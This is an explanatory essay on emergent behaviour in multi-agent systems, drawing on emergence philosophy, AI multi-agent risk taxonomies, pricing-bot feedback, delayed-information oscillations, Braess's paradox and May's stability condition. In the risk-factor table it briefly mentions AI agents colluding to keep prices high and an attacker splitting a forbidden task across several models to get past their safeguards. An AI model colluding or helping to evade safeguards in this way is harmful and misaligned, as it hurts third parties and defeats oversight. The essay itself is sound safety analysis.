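# Unexpected behaviour in complex multi-agent systems, and what understanding their interactions contributes to control

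## What is emergent behaviour, and why is it said to make control depend on interactions?

A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone meant them to. An agent here is any program, machine or person that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Examples of multi-agent systems include robots that share a warehouse floor and trading programs on a stock exchange. Many newer systems contain language-model agents. These are language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, that repeatedly plan, act through tools such as a web browser, and observe the result.

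People who build and study complex multi-agent systems repeatedly find behaviour that nobody designed and that tests of single agents did not reveal. They call this behaviour emergent because the system as a whole shows it when its parts interact, but no part shows it alone. Some conclude that nobody can control the system without understanding these interactions. Control here means bringing a system into an acceptable range of behaviour and keeping it there despite disturbances. An interaction is any way in which one part's behaviour changes another's. Its channel is the medium it passes through, such as a message, a price or a shared file.

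*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Suppose the town has 20 restaurants with 30 tables each, and 300 parties want to eat out on Friday. A single assistant does little harm, since it holds 20 of the 600 tables for a few hours. If all 300 parties use one, the fastest 30 assistants take every table. The other 270 parties get nothing, and if the cancellations come too late, 570 tables stand empty. Every assistant did what its user wanted, and they affected one another through the stock of free tables, without exchanging any messages.

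A restaurant owner who looks only at her own reservations might try to fix this by limiting each customer to one table. The limit would change nothing, because each assistant already books only one table per restaurant.

### Three things called emergent

Some properties of a whole are sums of the properties of its parts. The electricity bill of ten servers, for example, is the sum of ten bills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* lists tests for this proposed by the philosopher William Wimsatt. A property is a mere aggregate if it stays the same when the parts are swapped, reordered, or split up and regrouped, and if it grows in proportion to the number of parts. The number of tables that assistants have reserved passes these tests at first. Ten assistants hold 200 tables and twenty hold 400. But forty hold 600 rather than 800, and from then on what an assistant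 gets depends on which others came before it. Hammond and colleagues exclude "mere accumulations" from their definition of emergent behaviour for the same reason.

A more interesting kind of emergence follows entirely from the parts and their interactions, but one can find it only by simulating them. Bedau (1997) gave the standard definition in *Weak Emergence*. Suppose a system is made of many small parts, and a rule fixes how the state of each part changes from one moment to the next. A feature of the whole system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from this rule and the system's external conditions (its starting state and whatever enters from outside), but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly to see whether the feature appears.

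Bedau's illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three are, and otherwise dies. These are the only rules, and they contain nothing about movement. Yet one pattern of five living cells, the "glider", reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Another five-cell pattern, the "R pentomino", spreads outwards and throws off gliders as it grows. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it. People who did so found that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

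Bedau insists that the need to simulate is a fact about the world, not only about what people can work out, because even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the contrary view, which the philosopher Jessica Wilson put in 2013, that a definition based on what one can derive describes only knowledge. The dispute matters to someone trying to run a system because, if the missing shortcut is only a gap in theory, a better theory may supply it later. Bedau also concedes that a simulation can be too detailed and shapeless for anyone to understand how it reaches its result, so a person trying to control a system might predict what it will do without understanding it.

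The restaurant shortage comes from interactions, and no assistant shows it alone, but it is not weakly emergent by Bedau's strict standard because a few lines of arithmetic were enough to derive it. If the assistants also watched for one another's cancellations, rebooked, and learned to start earlier in the day, arithmetic would soon not be enough, and one would probably have to simulate the evening to know how many tables would be empty at eight o'clock. "Emergent behaviour" in the broad sense covers both versions, so the term alone does not imply that a behaviour was unpredictable.

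The strongest notion of emergence covers properties that do not follow from the parts at all. C. D. Broad, in a 1925 book quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that the characteristic properties of some wholes cannot "even in theory" be deduced from complete knowledge of the components in isolation or in other combinations. Later defenders added that such a whole has causal powers of its own that affect its parts. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and notes that its defenders kept citing the same few papers on embryos and consciousness, which were by then about 25 years old. Philosophers still debate whether consciousness is strongly emergent. The idea hardly applies to software, because each state of a running program follows from its code, its inputs and any random numbers it draws. Strong emergence would not help the argument about control either, because studying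 interactions could not help anyone predict a group's behaviour if that behaviour did not follow from the parts and their interactions.

### Anderson and the laws of each scale

Many discussions of emergence go back to *More Is Different*, a short essay by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys one set of fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could rebuild the world from those laws.

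His example begins with ammonia, a pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen slips back and forth through the triangle of hydrogens, turning the molecule inside out about 30 billion times a second. Over time the molecule favours neither orientation, as the symmetry of the underlying laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it invert. A sugar molecule from a living organism has about 40 atoms, twists in one direction, and never inverts. The same laws govern all four molecules, but they do not determine which way the sugar twists, and a chemist needs to know that. Superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold materials, shows how hard it can be to explain a system's behaviour from the fundamental laws. Physicists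 had all the laws they needed for 30 years before anyone explained it.

Anderson concluded that each scale needs its own laws and concepts. This supports the view that knowing the parts is not enough. It gives much less support to the view that one must trace the interactions, because one can often find a law at the scale of the whole by looking at the whole. Anderson notes that people could work out the regularity of crystals in the mid-19th century, long before quantum mechanics, without complicated reasoning. Similarly, anyone who has watched the glider for four steps can predict where it will be after a million, provided nothing gets in its way, without tracking each cell's neighbours.

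### The argument, and what could defeat it

The economist Herbert Simon had already stated the opening of the argument in modest terms. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described a complex system as one with many parts that "interact in a nonsimple way". The whole is then more than the sum of its parts in a practical sense only: even with the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction in hand, it is no trivial matter to infer what the whole will be like. One can believe that everything reduces to its parts, Simon wrote, and still have to study wholes. The argument about control takes this up and carries it further:

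1. What the whole does depends on the interactions among the parts as well as on the parts.
2. So knowledge of the parts does not settle what the whole will do.
3. To steer a system, one must know what an intervention in it will do.
4. So control requires knowledge of the interactions.

A measurement could show that step 1 is false for a particular system. The test is to run the same agents without contact and compare the result with what they do together. If nothing differs, the interactions contribute nothing that matters. In the restaurant case, the results do differ. All 300 assistants succeed when each has a private copy of the town, but 270 fail when they share the same town.

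The relevant evidence against step 2 would be a proof that a property composes, meaning that the whole has it whenever every part does. Some properties do compose. If no program in a group can write to a certain disk, and the group can act only through its members, then the group cannot write to it either, and nobody needs to study how the programs communicate to know this. Step 2 also depends on what counts as knowing a part. Someone who knew how each agent responds to every possible input, and how the agents are connected, would have everything needed to simulate the system. In practice, people learn about agents by testing them, usually one at a time, and step 2 is much stronger when knowledge of the parts comes from such tests. The reason, which Bedau gives in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, is that when a part's behaviour depends on the state of its neighbours,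 watching it alone or in simple settings does not reveal how it will behave in complicated ones.

A thermostat casts doubt on step 3, even though the step looks like common sense. It keeps a room near 20 degrees with no model of draughts, sunshine or the number of people present, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. Its design assumes only that heating makes the room warmer. Controllers that work with so little knowledge would not refute step 3 outright, but they would narrow it considerably.

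Someone who accepts all of this can still dispute step 4, because it may be possible to know what an intervention will do without understanding the interactions. If the restaurant owner has noticed that customers who pay a deposit nearly always turn up, she can demand deposits and fill her tables without knowing that the assistants exist. Cases where people control complex systems by relying on regularities of the whole would count against step 4, while it would be supported by cases where such a regularity broke down because the interactions had changed. For example, if the assistants learned to pay twenty deposits and reclaim nineteen of them an hour before dinner, the owner's rule would stop working and she would not know why.

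### From agent research to AI safety

The argument entered agent research largely through advocates of agents. In *On agent-based software engineering*, Jennings (2000) argued for building large software systems out of autonomous agents. He reasoned that components in a complex system will interact at times and for reasons that no designer can foresee, so it is futile to analyse all the possibilities in advance. He thought it better to give the components the ability to decide, while running, when and how to interact. One of his examples is a factory in which each part on the line has an agent that negotiates with the machines' agents. When a machine fails, the parts' agents make other arrangements without anyone having to redraw the day's schedule.

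The same flexibility produced what Jennings called the two major drawbacks of the approach: the patterns and outcomes of the interactions are inherently unpredictable, and emergent behaviour makes it extremely difficult, "sometimes impossible", to predict the behaviour of the overall system from its components. His paper is a qualitative analysis based on more than a decade of building industrial applications, and he acknowledged that it offers no theorem or experiment to support these claims. His account of how designers deal with the problem bears on step 4. They use interaction protocols whose properties they can analyse formally, impose rigid organisational structures, or limit what the agents may do to one another. Only the first method involves much understanding of interactions, and even there the designer has already made the interactions simple enough to understand. Jennings thought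 these restrictions also give up part of what agents are good for.

He also pointed out that complex systems are often "nearly decomposable". Interactions within a subsystem are typically at least ten times as frequent as those between subsystems, and more predictable. Where that holds, an engineer can treat the subsystems as almost independent and has far fewer interactions to consider.

Later work restated this difficulty more often than it tested it. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) repeats that simple local rules can lead to system-level phenomena that are hard to predict, verify or control. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) explains more specifically how the difficulty arises. A designer starts with a specification F* for the whole system. Because agents usually see only local information, the designer has to replace F* with a specification for each agent, F₁,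 …, F_N, and hope that together these are equivalent to F*. They seldom match it exactly, and emergent effects arise from the mismatch. On this account, one remedy is to divide the task differently, which again requires some knowledge of how the agents' parts of the task interact.

AI safety researchers took up the argument as language-model agents began to spread. Most had studied a single AI system, often with a single user, and asked whether the system was aligned, meaning that it acts according to the values and preferences of the person or organisation it works for. Hammond and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives may still produce disastrous outcomes together. They sort the possible failures by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

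Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. When everyone drives on the same side of the road, no driver gains by switching sides alone, so driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria. Problems arise when drivers who follow different conventions meet. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two language models, one trained to make way for ambulances by pulling to the right, as in the United States, and the other by pulling to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment shows that agents can fail together even when each correctly follows its own convention, although anyone who knew both conventions could have predicted this result.

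In this taxonomy, conflict is any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. The restaurant bookings are an example, since the 30 parties that got tables could have given up the ones they never used and still had the same dinner. Collusion is cooperation that others have good reason not to want, such as when pricing programs that should compete keep prices high together.

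Seven risk factors can bring these failures about:

| Risk factor | What it means |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not. A buyer who cannot check a used car may turn down a good one. |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents, or in who is connected to whom, greatly changes what the group does. |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour agents with undesirable habits. |
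| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and create feedback loops, chains of effects that return to their starting point and so change their own cause. |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises and miss deals that would help both sides, or they make threats that are all too believable. |
| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has. A termite colony builds a mound that no termite could. |
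| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents open new lines of attack. An attacker can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps and give them to different models. |

Hammond and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete or that its entries are mutually exclusive. The evidence for the entries is also uneven. They knew of no example of emergent agency among advanced AI agents, and called their discussion of it quite speculative. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the announcement accompanying the taxonomy in February 2025, said that most of the dynamics it describes had not yet emerged.

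Much of that taxonomy concerns agents that work for different people. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, written at the Gradient Institute in Australia, asked what remains of the problem when a single organisation configures and deploys every agent. Their examples are mundane: a personnel agent that processes a new employee has to deal with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up the pay. Even here, they write, a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents. They describe six ways for such a group to fail:

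- errors that spread from agent to agent
- messages that lose or distort information
- correlated behaviour, the tendency of agents built on the same model to make the same choice, and so the same mistake, in the same situation
- agents that talk one another into a false consensus
- agents with wrong assumptions about what the others know or want
- agents that each pursue a sensible local objective to the detriment of the whole

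Their slogan applies step 2 of the argument to safety, and they offer it as a premise. It means only that safety does not always carry over from the parts to the whole, so one case where it fails to is enough to establish the slogan, but not to show how often this happens. Reid and colleagues' practical advice does not follow the argument to its end either. Because the scientific understanding of language models is so limited, they tell organisations to test in stages, starting with simulations and only gradually exposing the system to real consequences.

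## How can parts that each work as designed produce a whole that does not?

Researchers in economics, computer science and ecology have calculated how a group can go wrong while every member does its job, which Reid and colleagues do not do. They have done this for several mechanisms, four of which are simple enough to work through by hand: feedback between programs, delay in the information that agents act on, incentives that lead everyone to the same bad choice, and the number and strength of the links. In each case, testing the parts alone would reveal nothing wrong, and a fairly small change to the interaction removes the problem.

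### Feedback: the $23 million book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91.

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes checking the book's Amazon page every day until he worked out how two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were using programs to set their prices. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

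Each rule makes commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book. Bordeebook had far more good customer ratings than most sellers, so it could hope that someone would pay extra for reliability. It would then have to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, so its own price had to be well above profnath's. Anyone who tested either program against a rival with a fixed price would have been satisfied. If the rival always charges $100, profnath's program sets a price of $99.83, bordeebook's sets one of $127.06, and neither price changes again.

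The trouble appears only when each program responds to the other. Let p be profnath's price. Bordeebook then sets its price at 1.270589p, and profnath's next price is 0.9983 × 1.270589p, or 1.268429p. The factor 1.268429 is the loop gain, the amount by which one trip round a feedback loop multiplies its input. After n rounds, profnath's price is 1.268429ⁿ × p. The following table starts from the first price that Eisen saw and applies only the two pricing factors.

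| Round | Profnath's price | Bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| 1 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| 2 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |
| 3 | $3,530,662 | $4,486,020 |
| 10 | $18,651,736 | $23,698,690 |

The calculation closely matches the recorded prices. Eisen noted a price of $3,536,675.57 at the end of his second day of watching, less than two dollars from the figure for round 2. The highest price, on 18 April, was $23,698,655.93, about $35 from the figure for round 10. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's program then reset its price to $134.97. At one round a day, the same two rules would have brought that price back to $23 million in about seven weeks.

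Any loop gain above 1 gives runaway growth. Even a gain of 1.01 would have doubled the prices every 70 rounds, instead of every three. A gain below 1 shrinks a disturbance in each round, and the small-gain theorem in control engineering extends this condition to much more general systems. For these two programs, though, a lower gain alone would not have produced a sensible price. If bordeebook had multiplied by 1.001, the gain would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have crept down towards zero, because each rule used only the other seller's price.

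The two programs had no reference price from outside the loop. Suppose that profnath's program averaged its usual undercutting price with $100, the seller's own estimate of the book's worth. Its next price would then be 50 + 0.634p dollars, where p is its current price. The price would settle at about $137. Because the loop gain is 0.634, an error of a million dollars would shrink to about $111 within 20 rounds.

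Eisen's remark that the programs had no "built-in sanity check" points to a cruder remedy. A ceiling of $200 on either seller's price would have stopped the rise without changing the pricing rule below that level. The seller who installed it would not have needed to know that the other seller used a program. But the price would probably have got stuck at the ceiling, and the seller would not have known why. In this case, then, a seller could have limited the damage without understanding the interaction, but would have needed to understand it to explain the failure and repair the pricing. The failure was unusually easy to explain because both rules were fixed formulas, unlike the behaviour of the language-model agents that researchers have since asked to set prices.

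### Delay: good decisions from old information

The booksellers' programs pushed prices away from any sensible value, but agents can also fail when they all push towards the right value, if they act on old information. Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg described this in 1988 in "The behavior of computational ecologies", a study of large numbers of programs that compete for resources such as processing time. Jeffrey Kephart, Hogg and Huberman showed in 1989 that simulated agents behave as the theory's equation predicts, according to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013).

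Youssefmir and Huberman give a numerical example in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*. If the resources are two servers, A and B, and f is the fraction of agents using A, each user of A receives a payoff of 4 + 7f − 5.333f². This payoff rises with f at first, as it might if users shared some of their work, and falls once f exceeds about two-thirds. Each user of B receives 7 minus three times the fraction on B, which equals 4 + 3f. The two payoffs are equal at f = 0.75, where everyone receives 6.25. No agent gains by moving from this split, so it is an equilibrium. It also gives the highest average payoff of any split.

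Agents reconsider their choice at random moments, at an average rate α. An agent that reconsiders compares the two payoffs, with an error whose typical size is σ, and picks the server that looks better. The information it uses is τ units of time old. For a large population this gives

df/dt = −α [ f(t) − ρ(f(t − τ)) ], where ρ(f) = ½ [ 1 + erf( (payoff of A − payoff of B) / 2σ ) ].

ρ is the probability that an agent picks A. The error function, erf, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so ρ is close to 0 when A looks much worse, exactly ½ when the servers look equal, and close to 1 when A looks much better. In the equation, the share of agents on A always moves towards ρ, which is calculated from the old figures.

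With no delay and no error, the agents settle at 75% on A. Now let their information be one time unit old, and let α = 1, which means that each agent reconsiders once per time unit on average. Suppose the share on A is rising and has just reached 75%. For one more time unit, A still looks better to the agents, and everyone who reconsiders picks it. The share on B falls by a factor of e (about 2.72), from 25% to 9%, which leaves A with 91%. The agents then learn that A is too full, and everyone who reconsiders picks B. The share on A falls back past 75% and keeps falling for one more time unit, reaching 28% before the agents learn that A is attractive again. The share swings between 28% and 91% indefinitely, with a full cycle every 3.3 time units.

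With a delay of five units, the share of agents on A swings between 0.5% and 99.8%. When nearly all agents are on A, they receive about 5.7 each, and when nearly all are on B, about 4.0, compared with 6.25 at the steady split. Yet at every moment, each agent has made the best choice its information allowed.

The delay needed to start the oscillation depends on how sharply the agents respond. Youssefmir and Huberman set σ at 0.25. With this error and no delay, the agents settle at about 70% on A, and if the reported share then rises by one percentage point, the share of agents who would pick A falls by about 3.4 points. This response, K = 3.4, is again a loop gain, but with the sign reversed, so the group corrects each deviation by 3.4 times its size. Agents with current information stop correcting as soon as the deviation has gone, but agents with old information keep correcting and overshoot.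 For small deviations, the equation gives a critical delay of arccos(−1/K) / √(K² − 1), which is 0.57 time units here, or slightly more than half the average time between an agent's decisions. A longer delay starts the oscillation. If K is below 1, no delay can start the oscillation.

Delay can also produce chaos, which is irregular motion in which tiny initial differences grow until they are as large as the motion itself. A simplified version can be worked out by hand. Suppose the agents receive a bulletin each morning with the previous day's share on A, and then all choose again. Each day's share is then ρ applied to the previous day's share. With σ = 0.35, the table below compares a group that starts with 50% of its members on A and an otherwise identical group that starts with 51%.

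| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 50% | 50 | 91 | 6 | 66 | 73 | 57 | 87 | 13 | 81 |
| Start at 51% | 51 | 91 | 6 | 68 | 70 | 66 | 74 | 53 | 90 |

For three days the groups are almost indistinguishable, but on day 7 one has 13% of its members on A and the other 53%. The swings are irregular because of the shape of the payoffs. A nearly empty server A gives no higher payoff than B, so a day when almost nobody uses A is followed by a day of moderate use rather than a full swing back. Youssefmir and Huberman solved the equation with a delay of five units for nearly all agents and also found that the group moved chaotically at first. Someone who knew every rule exactly and had measured the share on A to the nearest percentage point could not have predicted the second week, even though no random event drives these swings.

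One remedy is fresher information. A less obvious one is for the agents to judge the payoffs less accurately. Raising σ to 1 lowers K to about 0.7, below the critical value of 1. In the daily version the share on A then runs 50, 68, 57, 65, 60, and settles near 62%. The average payoff there is a steady 6.13, a little below the ideal 6.25. *Beliefs and Cooperation* reports a similar effect in a related model where members of a group decide whether to contribute to a common benefit. More uncertainty, or more diversity among the members, stabilised the group whatever the delay. Hogg and Huberman later obtained such diversity by rewarding effective strategies (*Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, 1991).

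Evaluating agents one at a time can therefore lead a buyer to choose agents that do worse as a group. By itself, an agent that judges payoffs accurately is better than one that often gets them wrong, but a thousand copies of it, all reading the same outdated bulletin, do worse than a thousand copies of the less accurate one.

### Incentives: the road that slows everyone down

A group can fail without runaway feedback or delay. In Braess's paradox, drivers with perfect information settle into a stable pattern in which they all arrive later than they did before the city built a new road. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) gives an example with 4,000 drivers.

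Every morning, 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city by one of two routes. The northern route starts with a narrow road to Norton, which takes x/100 minutes when x cars use it, and continues on a motorway that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route reverses the order: a 45-minute motorway to Sutton, then a narrow road into the city that takes x/100 minutes. If 3,000 drivers go north and 1,000 go south, the trips take 75 and 55 minutes respectively (Nowé, 2012, *Selfish routing*), so some northern drivers will switch. They stop switching when each route has 2,000 cars and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

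Now the city opens a link from Norton to Sutton, so short that crossing it takes no time. A driver can take the narrow road to Norton, cross over, and take the other narrow road into the city, avoiding both motorways. The first driver to try this gets to work in 40 minutes instead of 65, and others follow. If k drivers use the link and the rest divide evenly between the old routes, each narrow road carries 2,000 + k/2 cars. A trip over the link then takes 40 + k/100 minutes, and a trip on either old route takes 65 + k/200 minutes.

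| Drivers using the link | Minutes over the link | Minutes on an old route | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 (for the first to try it) | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 (for anyone who leaves it) | 80 |

The link is faster than the old routes in every row of the table, so drivers keep switching to it until all 4,000 use it and everyone needs 80 minutes. Heidelberg University's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* shows that a driver who goes back to an old route alone needs 85 minutes. The best average a traffic controller could achieve is just under 65 minutes, which corresponds to the row with 500 drivers on the link.

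A driver who switches considers only her own travel time. One of the last drivers to switch saves about five minutes, but she adds a hundredth of a minute to the trips of almost 4,000 other people, or about 40 minutes in total. Before the link opened, each driver used only one of the two narrow roads, but the link leads everyone to use both.

Whether the new road does harm also depends on how many people drive. Third Bit's *Braess's Paradox* (2026) models the network with N drivers, narrow roads that take α minutes per car, and motorways that take c minutes. A trip takes αN/2 + c minutes without the new road and 2αN minutes when everyone uses it. With the example's values of α = 0.01 and c = 45, the road helps as long as there are fewer than 3,000 drivers. With 2,000, it shortens every trip from 55 minutes to 40. A trial during the school holidays could therefore show shorter trips, and the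 city would find the problem only once normal traffic returned.

Closing the link restores the 65-minute trip. Admitting only 500 cars a day makes the average trip slightly shorter still, although those 500 get a much faster trip than everyone else. To choose between these remedies, the city has to know which roads slow down with traffic and which routes combine them. All it has to know about the drivers is that they prefer shorter trips.

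A theorem also limits how bad the outcome can be. In any road network where travel times rise linearly with traffic, selfish drivers spend at most 4/3 as much time in total as they would under the best possible plan. The ratio here is 80 to 64.7, or about 1.24. The theorem applies even to networks that nobody has studied in detail, but it doesn't cover roads whose travel times climb steeply as they fill up, where the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

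### The number and strength of links: May's condition

In the examples so far, someone could identify the fault, which was a product of two factors, an old bulletin or a short link. A system may have far too many interactions for anyone to do this. In 1972, Robert May asked what one can tell about such a system from only the number of its parts and the typical strength of their links.

His subject was ecology. Many ecologists believed that complexity makes an ecosystem stable, because a rich web of species has many ways to absorb the loss of one of them. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes May's paper as something of a polemic against this view and his model as a counterexample. He imagined species that each return to their normal numbers after a small disturbance, and then linked them at random. He found that such a system is almost certainly stable when it is large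 and

σ√(SC) < d,

and almost certainly unstable when the left side is larger than the right. The symbols mean the following:

- S is the number of species, or of parts in general.
- C is the connectance, the probability that one part directly affects another.
- σ is the typical strength of a link: the standard deviation of the effects, which are positive as often as negative.
- d is self-regulation, the rate at which a part would return to normal if nothing else affected it.

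A system is stable here if it returns to its resting state after a small disturbance. The square root appears because random effects partly cancel. A part subject to SC pushes of typical size σ, some up and some down, receives a total push of about σ√(SC) rather than σSC. The system becomes unstable when these combined pushes are stronger than each part's tendency to return to rest.

When C = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and d = 1, the left side is 0.5 for a system of 10 parts, and disturbances die away. With 40 parts it is exactly 1, which is the limit for stability. With 90 parts it is 1.5, and the fastest-growing disturbance doubles about every 1.4 time units. The parts and individual links in the 90-part system are no different from those in the 10-part system, so thorough testing of the smaller system would have given a developer no warning. Halving the strength of the links raises the limit from 40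 parts to 160.

May's condition uses four numbers, three of them statistics about the whole web, and does not refer to any particular interaction. If it held generally, one could judge whether a large system was stable while knowing very little about who affects whom. The main objection, which a good deal of evidence supports, is that real networks are not random.

#### Does the pattern of the links matter more?

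Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, kept the number and strength of links between species the same and changed only how the two effects in each pair were matched. A growing fox population reduces the number of rabbits, while more rabbits lead to more foxes. These effects have opposite signs and tend to undo a disturbance. When two species help each other or harm each other, the effects have the same sign and tend to reinforce a disturbance.

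The correlation between the two effects in a pair, ρ, represents this mathematically, and May's condition becomes σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < d. In the numerical example above, ρ is −0.64 for predators and prey and +0.64 for an equal mixture of mutual help and mutual harm. Allesina and Tang compared the resulting limits with simulations of 1,000 systems of each size.

| How links are paired | Unstable in theory from | Largest size at which at least half the simulated systems were stable |
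|---|---|---|
| At random | 41 species | 50 species |
| Predator and prey | 303 species | 314 species |
| Mixed mutual help and mutual harm | 15 species | 17 species |

The pattern changes the limit on the number of species by a factor of 20, although C, σ and d are the same in each row. Predator–prey systems can be stable at any size if the effects in each pair are coupled tightly enough.

Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, calculated how much self-regulation each of 116 real food webs, from seas, lakes and land, would need to be stable. Neither the number of species nor the connectance made any difference, and May's combined measure, σ√(SC), explained only 4% of the variation. To find out why, they randomised parts of the webs' structure. Natural webs have many weak links and a few strong ones. When link strengths were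 drawn from a normal distribution instead, complexity became destabilising and explained 64% of the variation. Breaking the pairing between predator and prey effects had a smaller effect, with complexity explaining 20%. May's prediction largely held once the webs were random, which suggests that it is correct for random webs but that real food webs have a non-random structure.

Two reservations apply to this result. The link strengths came from models of fisheries and other ecosystems that assume inflows and outflows balance, not from direct observation of disturbances. Jacquet and colleagues also disagree with Allesina and Tang, whose earlier paper found that weak links destabilise predator–prey systems when all else is equal. Allesina and Tang did conjecture that weak links and realistic food-web structure might be harmful separately but stabilising together.

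Natural webs might also have stabilising patterns because webs without them did not last long enough to be studied. A group of software agents that a company connected last week has not gone through this selection. May's random web could therefore be a better guide to a new system than to an old forest, though only measurements of how strongly the agents affect one another would settle that.

#### Stability from the form of the interaction

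Another criticism is that May picked the strength of each link independently and gave every part the same self-regulation. Meena, Hens and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic stability of complex networks*, derived both quantities from standard models of how the parts interact, including models of epidemics, gene regulation and species that benefit one another.

In their epidemic model, a person with k contacts is less sensitive to each of them, in proportion to 1/k, so k contacts together exert about the same push as one. The person's own tendency to return to the usual state grows in proportion to k. The best-connected people, who would threaten stability most in May's model, are therefore the hardest to disturb, and a sufficiently large network of this kind with very well-connected members must be stable. Other forms of interaction follow May's rule, and in a third class stability depends on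 the exact rates. Meena and colleagues predicted the class of each of 2,077 networks from the form of the interaction and the spread of contacts, and about 96% behaved as predicted. They built these networks according to their own theory, so the result confirms the mathematics but does not show that it fits nature.

A stable system is not necessarily under control. In the epidemic model's stable state, the disease keeps circulating, so a health authority that wants to end the epidemic would have to overcome that stability.

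Someone responsible for a particular system may not care how a typical random one behaves. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited* (Thorne, 2026) replaces May's statistics with a test for a single known network. The test is whether there is some measure of a disturbance's size that always shrinks over time. If there is, the system returns to rest after any small disturbance. Engineers have efficient methods of searching for such a measure.

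Suppose each additional unit of rabbits raises the fox population's growth by 3, and each additional unit of foxes lowers the rabbit population's growth by 1. The simplest version of Thorne's test splits these effects into an imbalance of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and a balanced exchange of (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The exchange moves a disturbance back and forth between the species without making it larger, so its strength does not affect the result. The test guarantees stability if each species' self-regulation exceeds the imbalance of 1. A more flexible version allows different weights for the two species. With a weight of 3 for rabbits and 1 for foxes, the imbalance disappears, and the pair is stable with any self-regulation, however weak.

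May's result still describes how such guarantees typically fail as webs without any structure grow, and Thorne does not claim to have refuted it. May's condition needs only a few statistics, but it gives the wrong answer if the links have a pattern that those statistics miss. Thorne's test is reliable for small disturbances, but it requires knowing the strength of every link.

#### When links and delay combine

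In *Predicting oscillations in complex networks with delayed feedback*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) modelled species that benefit one another, where each species responds late to its own crowding. They reduced the network to a single number, which for random links is the average number of partners plus one, and used it to calculate the delay at which the populations begin to oscillate. They then tested the prediction on an electronic circuit that they had programmed to follow the equations for 100 species.

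| Connectance | Predicted critical delay | Oscillation in the circuit began between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.16 and 0.18 |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 and 0.12 |
| 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 and 0.10 |

Doubling the number of links halved the delay the system could tolerate. An operator who added connections to a system that had been stable despite its delays could therefore start an oscillation without making any part slower. Because the circuit followed the model's own equations, the experiment tests whether one number can stand in for thousands of possible links, not whether real species behave this way.

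Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the system's behaviour without using its equations. They trained a machine-learning program on recordings of the system at delays of 0.23, 0.24 and 0.25, and it correctly predicted the oscillations at 0.28 without being given the network or the strengths of its links.

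## Do safety guarantees for each part carry over to the whole?

Sound parts can form a faulty whole, but the parts of airliners and operating systems usually work together, even though different companies built and tested them separately. Their designers rely on properties that compose, meaning that they carry over from the parts to the whole. Without such properties, engineers would have to inspect the inside of every component again whenever they connected two of them. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, adds that vendors are often unwilling to allow such inspections.

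Suppose an engineer has proved that a payment program never pays out more than $1,000 at a time, whatever requests it receives. The proof still holds when the program is connected to others, because the connection only affects which requests it receives. If all fifty payment programs in a company have this limit, no single payment in the company exceeds $1,000. If the engineer has only tested requests from human clerks, the tests don't establish that the limit holds when another program sends the requests. The limit on single payments also doesn't restrict the company's total spending, since fifty programs can each pay many times.

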